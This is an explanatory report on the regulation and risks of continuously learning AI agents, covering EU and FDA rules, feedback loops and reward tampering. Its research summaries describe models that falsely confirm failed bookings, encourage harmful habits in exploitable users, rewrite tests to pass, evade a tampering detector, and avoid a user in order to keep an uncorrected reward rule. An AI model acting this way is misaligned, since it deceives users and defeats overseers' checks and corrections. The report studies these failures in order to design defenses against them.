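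These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The Commission must publish guidance by September 2, 2027 on plans for monitoring systems after release.

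High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". The Commission's *Recital 128* exempts changes from continued learning if the developer determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. It may be hard to predict what an open-ended loop will change. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, finds it unclear how this rule fits with the EU's separate rules for medical devices.

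The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets makers of medical software get changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises them to describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. The section on methods in the 2024 edition covers data management, retraining, performance tests and update procedures. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

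For instance, a plan for software that detects skin cancer might allow the manufacturer to retrain it every three months on biopsy results and release the new version only if it misses no more cancers than the old one. The plan would not cover a later change to reward the software for agreeing with doctors instead.

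## Using feedback from people the agent can influence

A person who rates an agent has usually just read what the agent wrote, so the agent can raise its score by doing better work or by changing what that person believes. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and the booking fails. The user would rate an honest report of the failure 2 out of 10 and a confirmation 9. If the agent falsely confirms the booking, it gets the 9 without having to tamper with sensors, logs or tests. An agent scored on its forecasts of the temperature in Dallas can't raise its score this way, because its forecasts don't affect the temperature.

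### Four weaknesses of human feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why users may reward behavior that harms them or others. Users like agreement, judge too soon, and can't see everything the agent did, and a few deliberately steer it toward harm.

The evidence that people like agreement is strong. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day workweek with one of four versions of the same model, which differed only in their instructions. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. On a separate test in which the user kept pushing wrong answers, 81.9% of its final answers were correct, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. But people rated their satisfaction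 with the accurate version at 3.76 out of 5, and with the ordinary one at 4.41. Two versions instructed to be more agreeable scored no higher than the ordinary one, which already sided with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on standard tests.

Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. An experiment on advice about personal conflicts suggests that the content matters. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic (overly agreeable) answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. According to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, making the tone more neutral while keeping the content the same made no difference. People who talked to the sycophantic version came away more convinced that they were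 right and less willing to repair the relationship. Training on their ratings would reinforce the advice that left them worse off.

Users also tend to rate advice within seconds, while its consequences can take weeks to appear. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They flagged those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as those in which Claude wrote a user's messages to a romantic partner word for word. The flagged conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their own values, often with regret. But it was above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false.

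These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers. Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs is also rare, and appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

Even a careful and patient user can't judge work they don't see. A programmer who reads a coding agent's summary usually doesn't check the 200 tool calls behind it. If the agent says it looked at every place where a function is used, the programmer will probably believe it.

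Users can also deliberately steer the agent. For example, someone who wants help with a crime can reward answers that provide it. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that their reward model for "Love" reactions sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users rarely react with "Love" when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they kept those examples and relied on a separate safety reward to offset their effect.

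### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains repeatedly on feedback with these weaknesses. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single outputs marked good or bad, and used the new version in the next round. This is a small online loop, although they ended it when the reward leveled off.

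They used almost 130,000 opening situations in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | To claim that the booking succeeded, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
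| Action advice | A user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political leaning | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some action-advice conversations. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the result doesn't depend on one model or on its small size.

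### Targeting a small minority

At first, every simulated user in the therapy-talk setting gave exploitable feedback, which is unrealistic because many real people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could read a short profile of each user, and the profiles of the 2% described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and to give everyone else sensible advice.

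A hypothetical calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose harmful encouragement raises the rating by 3 points from an exploitable user and lowers it by 4 points from anyone else. If the model encourages everyone, the average changes by

0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 4 = −3.86.

If the model encourages only the exploitable users, the average rises by 0.06, a tiny gain that nothing offsets. A model that is unsure whether a user is exploitable gains from encouraging them whenever the chance is above 4/7, or about 57%.

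As with other rare harms, a KL penalty does little to prevent this. If the model's replies to the 2% move 10 nats from the reference policy and its other replies don't change, the average divergence is only 0.2 nats.

The model learned to target exploitable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. When the two groups' profiles differed only in favorite color, it targeted people who liked red. In another version, nothing distinguished the groups at the start, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users.

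The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original model on standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, because those benchmarks didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behavior.

### Safety data and AI judges as filters

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations. But it improved the model's benchmark scores, which could give developers a false sense of security.

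They also had a stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the harmful conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best.

In booking assistance, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to catch because a good travel agent might ask the same thing. In therapy conversations and political questions, the judge removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the remaining borderline ones.

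Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers let a trained model think before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This finding comes from an informal reading of examples, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

The researchers built the weaknesses into the simulated users, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. Some details are also unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and users who take the harmful action in the action-advice setting always have a good experience afterwards. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, because training on longer ones was unstable and didn't make the model noticeably more harmful.

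Williams and colleagues did not test with real users, which would have been expensive and, in settings like therapy conversations, possibly unethical. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people give feedback like this. The ratings from Claude users make that assumption plausible, since some people gave a thumbs-up to conversations that had apparently left them with false beliefs. It remains unknown how much harm would follow in a real product.

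### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure with real users was an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. For this update, it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the user ratings.

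The update generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

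The A/B tests tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Like Cursor's A/B tests, they partly measured what training had targeted, so they were poor evidence that the new reward was safe.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

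OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

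This was a periodic update, the latest of several since May 2024, rather than a continuous loop. OpenAI trained, tested and released a candidate, and had a recent good version to go back to. But a continuous loop has the same risk that an added signal will dilute a better one, and the same weakness if releases are approved using the kind of rating the model trained on.

The problem would be harder to notice in a loop. The GPT-4o change arrived all at once, so people could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier. A loop could spread the same change over hundreds of releases. A loop that released a version every five hours would also have produced about 19 more versions in the four days between the start of the GPT-4o release and the start of its rollback.

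### Hearts and engagement at Meta

Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions shows how adding one reward signal can dilute another. Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and added a weight of 0.3 on the predicted chance of a "Love" reaction. Helpfulness then made up 54% of the total weight instead of 70%, and the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. When the weight on "Love" reactions was 0.1, the score fell by 4%.

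Users send hearts to only about one message in 1,000, so the 28% rise in hearts amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 messages. That is a small benefit for a model that became less helpful. The few users who send hearts also have a lot of influence, because the researchers made messages with hearts 10% of the reward model's training data, about 100 times their natural share, to get enough positive examples.

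People often send a heart as they leave a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. This explains why the share of the optimized model's replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in one conversation it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only for replies that also score well on helpfulness, but they had not yet tried this.

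Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Sharma and colleagues found that potential harm to users was also concentrated in personal areas such as relationships, so approval may be least reliable in the areas where it increased most.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Over 15 months, developers optimized a chat model for engagement in 15 rounds, with monitoring and safeguards against overfitting. Engagement kept growing, and violations of instructions fell by 78%, so optimizing for engagement doesn't have to make a model worse at following instructions. But the rounds were slow, at about one a month, and engagement is as imperfect a measure here as it was at Chai.

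### Training models to win sales, votes or attention

Replacing ratings with outcomes such as sales may not avoid these problems, because a seller can also increase sales by misleading customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two messages for each item, and 20 simulated people with different personalities commented on them and picked one. In the more effective of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the message that most of them preferred and to predict their comments.

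After training, GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm. It flagged these shares:

| Task and type of harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
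| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

Most of the increases are small, however. El and Zou's headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, is an increase from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. About four more of Qwen's sales pitches contained misrepresentation after training, and the trained model hardly sold more than the original. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training, which El and Zou don't explain.

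El and Zou also asked real people which of two pitches would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's pitch over the original's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. So what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on real ones, though they judged the pitches and not the products.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found a larger effect with a more direct reward. It trained two small Qwen3 models solely on how far they shifted a listener's beliefs. The models used over 25% more misaligned strategies, such as coercion and exploiting a listener's weaknesses, and made up more than four times as many facts.

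### Checks a team can run

A team can ask for a second rating once users have had time to find out what happened, for example on the day of the flight or a month after a code edit. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and Liu, 2025) explains why this helps. Someone who rates an answer immediately is partly rating a forecast of the outcome, and the agent's words can influence that forecast. The paper's method shows raters a plausible simulated outcome before they give feedback. Models trained this way did better on benchmarks of truthfulness and trustworthiness than models trained on immediate ratings.

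Software separate from the agent should ask for the late rating. Late ratings would expose a false booking confirmation but may not expose a false belief the user still holds. Like other slow outcomes, late ratings are more useful for checking a fast feedback loop than for training it.

Splitting results by user group can reveal harm that an average hides. If an agent starts giving harmful advice to 2% of its users, satisfaction may rise in every group, so the team should also compare independent judgments of quality and look for groups whose ratings rose while their advice got worse. Han and colleagues split their results by type of conversation, which is a good place to start. But the harmed users may share a trait that the team is unlikely to check, such as their favorite color. To help find such cases, the team can also send the agent the same request with different user profiles and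 look for changes in the advice that the profile doesn't justify.

Finally, a team can pay a panel to rate a sample of real conversations and never train on the ratings. Panel members should see everything the agent did, including failed tool calls, and should not be the people who talked to it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about an outside rater, so it can't tailor its behavior to them. Panel members may still prefer answers that match their own views, so they should know the relevant facts before they judge. As with a reused test suite, the team must also not keep adjusting the reward to raise the panel's scores.

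A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of users. The panel should therefore read extra conversations on personal topics and extra ones that earned unusually high rewards.

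## Protecting outcome measurements from tampering

An agent can also raise its reward without influencing anyone, by tampering with the measurements. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. A reward channel consists of similar software, and an agent that does real work often has access to some of it.

The agent's target can be the thing measured, the record of it, or the code or model that scores the record:

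| Target | An agent that runs a shop | An agent that maintains software |
|---|---|---|
| Thing measured | Buys its own stock with the shop's money, so that sales rise | Keeps the one page that an uptime monitor visits running while the rest of the site is down |
| Record | Deletes refunds from the sales ledger | Removes crashes from the error log |
| Scorer | Sets the weight on complaints to zero | Rewrites a test so that it always passes |

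Changing the scorer usually does the most damage. A fake sale distorts one reward, while a changed weight distorts every reward until somebody notices.

Tampering differs from exploiting a badly chosen reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) mentions a boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets and losing every race. The game counted the targets correctly, but its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. A self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination is tampering, because it has broken the link between the facts and the reading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) allows for some normal variation in that link, such as a camera turning, and counts it as tampering when the agent pushes the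 link outside the range its designers intended. The shop that buys its own stock is a borderline case, because the sales really happened but no longer show that customers wanted the goods.

### Why one source of reward can't expose its own errors

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues model a reward channel with a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. They prove that no agent can reliably learn the true reward unless this function is limited in some way.

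Suppose a shop agent can sell through a website or by phone, and it observes a reward of 0 for the website and 1 for the phone. These readings could be correct, or they could be reversed, so that the true reward is 1 for the website and 0 for the phone. The agent observes the same rewards in both cases, so it acts the same way in both, and whatever it earns in one case it misses in the other. Every agent's worst-case loss, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is therefore at least half the maximum possible loss.

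Suppose that at most one of the two places gives false readings. An ordinary agent observes the reward for each option only while using it, which leaves three possibilities: both readings are right, the website is really worth 1, or the phone is really worth 0. But if the agent can get a reading for both options from either place, and the two places agree, the readings must be right, because otherwise both places would be wrong.

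Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each state's reward either from a place that is certainly safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that could be corrupt. For example, if two places could be corrupt, five are enough, because at least three will give the true reward. The proof depends on a trustworthy value for q. If all the places could be wrong in the same way, their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

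Even a more sophisticated agent needs extra sources. The same paper considers an agent that treats observed rewards as evidence about the true reward instead of maximizing them directly. In some simple environments with 100 risky states, at most two of them corrupt, this agent can still fall short by 0.99 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. After exploring, it settles on the state whose reading looks best, which can be a corrupt one.

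When extra sources aren't available, the agent can optimize less aggressively. A "quantilizing" agent picks at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of picking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, the average loss is at most about 0.06 per step. This is a good result for a sensor with a few rare faults, but it is less reassuring if the agent can create new ones, since the share of corrupt states can then grow.

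### Which designs give an agent a reason to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study incentives using causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing can affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward, though such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists.

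For an ordinary shop agent, the diagram has a square for Monday's action and a diamond for Tuesday's reward. One path between them goes through a circle for the state of the shop on Tuesday. The owner wants the agent to use this path, earning more reward by stocking better goods. Another path goes through a circle for Tuesday's scoring rule. The agent can also earn more reward by changing this rule, so it may have a reason to tamper with it.

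The designers can cut this second path by having the agent judge all future outcomes by Monday's rule, which it can no longer change. But Tuesday's rule will still guide what the agent does on Tuesday. This leaves a longer path, from Monday's action to Tuesday's rule, then to Tuesday's action, Wednesday's shop and Wednesday's reward. An agent that takes this path into account has a reason to keep Monday's rule in place, even if the owner is trying to correct a mistake in it. The designers can remove that incentive too by having the agent plan as if Monday's rule would guide all its later actions, although it won't.

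Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent should collect diamonds. The initial rule wrongly rewards rocks instead. The rule gets corrected if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. The best strategy for each design is:

| Design | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Makes both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both |
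| Uses the current rule and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the current rule and ignores future changes | Doesn't avoid the user or tamper, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about the right rule | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The third design requires the scoring rule to affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can see the rule, for example, an agent might change the rule to convince them that it will cooperate. The fourth design depends on assumptions about how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction.

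These designs protect the scorer but not the information it receives. A fake picture of a diamond in front of the camera can earn reward under the current scoring rule as easily as under a future one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent according to its own beliefs about the world. An agent that has put up a fake picture knows that no diamond is there, so it would get no reward. This works only if the scorer can read those beliefs accurately and the agent has had some chance to observe the truth. They leave turning these principles into practical training methods to later work.

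### Would advanced agents take control of their reward?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with its reward even if the original measurement were perfect. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward.

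Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded, so the agent can't tell which determines its reward. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper. From then on, the agent tries to maximize the number the camera records, regardless of how good the world is.

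The danger is that the agent can then always use more energy to make it slightly less likely that an asteroid, a fault or a person will disturb the camera. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would eventually leave people no energy for things like growing food.

The argument assumes that the agent learns how the world works without strong built-in beliefs about where its reward comes from, tests rival explanations when testing takes little effort, plans over the long term, and can intervene in its feedback. The catastrophic outcome also requires that an agent can gain that much power and would beat people in a direct contest.

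Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss five kinds of agent that might avoid tampering: those that consider only the near future, imitate people, quantilize, avoid risk, or infer people's goals from their behavior. They have concerns about all five. For example, an agent that looks only a minute ahead has no reason to build a fortress around its camera, but it is also of little use for running a business.

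Another reply is that developers could tell the agent to make the world better. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen answers that there is no clear way to turn that instruction into a program for choosing actions. This answer is weaker now that language-model agents follow written instructions, though developers still use rewards to train them. The most important objection is that trained models may not pursue reward at all. The tampering argument is convincing for an idealized planner that maximizes future reward, but much less certain for a language model.

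A live training loop can reinforce tampering that the agent never planned, for example if a coding agent accidentally breaks the error log and its reward rises.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

The simplest defense is to keep records and scoring on systems the agent can't write to. For instance, the shop agent could request a refund, while a separate payment service issues and records it. The main drawback is that this slows work down. Programmers often have to change a test when they change what a function is supposed to do, so if a coding agent can't edit the tests, a person or another system must make those changes.

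This defense also doesn't protect the thing being measured, since the shop agent can still buy its own stock. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add that a capable enough agent may find a way around isolation or encryption. That is a good reason to have other defenses too, but it doesn't justify giving today's agents access they don't need.

A company can compare separate measurements, such as the shop's ledger, the bank's record of deposits and the delivery company's record of parcels. If only one of the three can be wrong, the company can rely on the two that agree. But if two of them get their figures from a database that the agent can edit, those two may agree and both be wrong.

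Records that nobody has tampered with can also disagree. For example, a refund may appear in the ledger three days before it reaches the bank. The company must either investigate many innocent mismatches or tolerate small ones, which could let small amounts of tampering go undetected.

### Feedback on actions the agent didn't take

An agent has an incentive to tamper when taking an action can raise the score given to that action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, remove this incentive by drawing two actions independently from the policy at each step. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other, taking its likely long-term consequences into account. Training uses only that rating.

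Suppose a coding agent chooses equally often between fixing a bug, which the supervisor rates 1, and tampering, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. In ordinary training, a fix scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time whichever action the supervisor is rating, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. The fix averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so training favors the fix.

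The mathematics is short. Let δ be the honest rating of the judged action k in situation s, and c the amount that tampering adds. The average update is

E[(δ + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term factors into two averages because the agent drew its two actions independently. One of them, the average of ∇ log π(k | s), is always zero, so the term disappears and the update is the same as it would be without tampering.

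The proof fails if tampering raises ratings for some actions more than others. Suppose the agent alters the scorer so that only tampering gets the extra 10 points. If it tampers with probability p, the average rating for tampering is 10p, compared with 1 for a fix. Training favors the fix when p is below 10% and tampering when p is above 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method often works in such cases if tampering starts rare, but they haven't proved it.

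They tested it in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
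| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from tampering, so 6% is roughly the rate at which agents disturb the blocks by accident. Most of the improvement came from using approval at all. An agent that maximizes approval for its next action has no reason to seek out the blocks, and Uesato and colleagues found that it tampered only when it came across them on its way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. In a second pair of agents, which used a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

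The supervisor in these experiments was a network trained on the true rewards and was far better informed than a typical human. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, so human ratings would have been very expensive.

Decoupled approval has a more basic drawback for a system that learns from real outcomes, because nobody can observe the sales from a price the shop didn't set or the crashes from an edit the agent didn't make. The supervisor has to predict them, so the developers lose the real-world evidence that made this kind of training attractive. Decoupled approval may still be worth using for the few actions that could affect the reward channel, such as changes to logging or tests.

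### Training against a tampering detector

The second row of the table shows how badly a detector can fail as part of the reward. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on labeled examples to detect tampering. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that wasn't in its training data. They then used its output as a penalty in training, and ended an episode whenever the output put the probability of tampering above 50%. The agent eventually learned to move the blocks in a way the detector missed, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time.

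The same detector also helped with an agent that had no incentive to tamper. It cut accidental tampering from 6% to 2% and lowered the average return only slightly, from 14.8 to 14.4. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detectors with training methods that don't reward tampering. They also suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. In an endless loop, however, developers would make that decision thousands of times, which would select for tampering that the detector misses.

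*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) likewise recommends that future work train a policy and measure success more directly, and also build better benchmarks. As with reward models, accuracy on a fixed set of examples poorly predicts how well a detector will work in training. The paper also suggests using tampering to test methods that examine a model's internals, which might reveal that the model represents a measurement as false.

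A more recent detector, TRACE, measures how much reasoning a model needs. It cuts off the model's reasoning at progressively earlier points, on the theory that a model with a shortcut can reach a high reward without most of it. This could catch a hack that leaves no evidence in any file, but a model might also need little reasoning because the task is easy.

### Catching tampering by comparing files

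*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where tampering is easy to detect. The model must combine the given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the model's answer solves the original problem.

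A model can earn the proxy reward without solving the original problem by changing the numbers, the target or the test. Software can catch this by comparing the returned files with the originals. If the test passes and the problem and test are unchanged, the answer must be right.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight small open models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. They then added an earlier step, training models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Several models that hadn't cheated before then learned to do so during reinforcement learning. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96% of problems, almost always by rewriting the test. A smaller model that had learned to cheat without any examples instead changed the target to a number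 it could reach.

The researchers tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Remedy | Cheating | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to change the test | Below 20% | Levels off near 40% |
| Stricter version of the instruction | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
| Telling the model to cheat in training, then removing that instruction | Below 20% | Falls early, then partly recovers |
| Flat penalty for cheating | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps improving |
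| Removing the cheating examples before training | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

With the flat penalty, an honest solution gets a reward of 1, a dishonest pass gets 1 − p, and a failure gets 0. Khalifa and colleagues tried values of p from 0.25 to 0.75, and larger penalties suppressed cheating better. This makes sense because an honest attempt that succeeds with probability s has a higher average reward than cheating only if s is above 1 − p. That threshold falls from 75% when p is 0.25 to 25% when p is 0.75.

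The formula may also explain why performance held up. The penalty lowers the reward for cheating but not for honest solutions, and GRPO compares the model's eight attempts at each problem with each other. If one attempt is honest and seven cheat, all eight earn 1 without a penalty, so training doesn't favor the honest one. With p at 0.5, the average is about 0.56, so the honest attempt scores well above average and the others slightly below it.

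The penalty's effect also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on the HumanEval benchmark and from 14% to 3% on a set of harder problems.

The results probably differ from those of Uesato's experiment because of the detector. The trained network in that experiment missed some kinds of tampering, which the agent could find, whereas a file comparison misses none. Khalifa and colleagues describe the penalty as less demanding than training on the true reward, because it needs only a tampering detector. In this environment, though, the comparison and the test together reveal the true reward for every passing answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence for penalties with a nearly perfect detector, but weak evidence for penalties with an ordinary one. When the original test is available, running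 it from a read-only copy is simpler than using a penalty. Khalifa and colleagues also recommend keeping tests separate from the files a model can edit.

### When there is no original to compare with

A shop has no original copy of this month's sales to check the agent's records against, so the closest substitute is a record that the agent can't edit, such as the bank's. A company can also create cases with known answers. It could place a test order, return the goods and check that the refund appears in the ledger, or trigger a harmless crash and check that the error log includes it. The agent must not be able to recognize these cases, or it may report them honestly and falsify the rest.

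Random audits come closer to the true outcome. An auditor might call a customer to ask whether the goods arrived, or have an engineer confirm that a bug is gone. If a fake sale adds 1 to the reward and the auditor checks 1% of sales, the penalty for a detected fake must exceed 100 for faking to lower the reward on average. If the auditor also mistakes 2% of honest sales for fakes, a penalty of about 100 lowers the average reward for an honest sale by about 0.01 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.02, which is tolerable. But large, rare penalties make the reward noisy. Checking 10% of sales would allow a penalty one-tenth as large, but auditing would cost ten times as much.

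If audit results are used to penalize an agent during training, the agent can learn to fake the kinds of sales that auditors find hard to check. The company should choose which sales to audit only after they are complete, and keep some audit results out of training to check whether the audits used in training still catch fake sales.

Auditors also need to look beyond the records. If the shop agent buys its own goods, the shop's ledger will match the bank's and the delivery company's records, because the money moved and the parcel arrived. Auditors will discover the problem only if they find out who the customer was.

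## Detecting reward hacking in a live loop and undoing it

Protected records and random audits prevent some hacks, but a company that trains an agent for years should expect others to get through. The company needs to notice these early and be able to restore the agent to its state before the hack.

### Warning signs

Every sign of hacking can also have an innocent cause, so each one calls for a check before anyone acts on it:

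| What to watch | What it may mean | Innocent explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises while audited outcomes stay flat | The model is exploiting errors in the reward | The audit is too small to show a real gain | Audit more sessions from the newest version |
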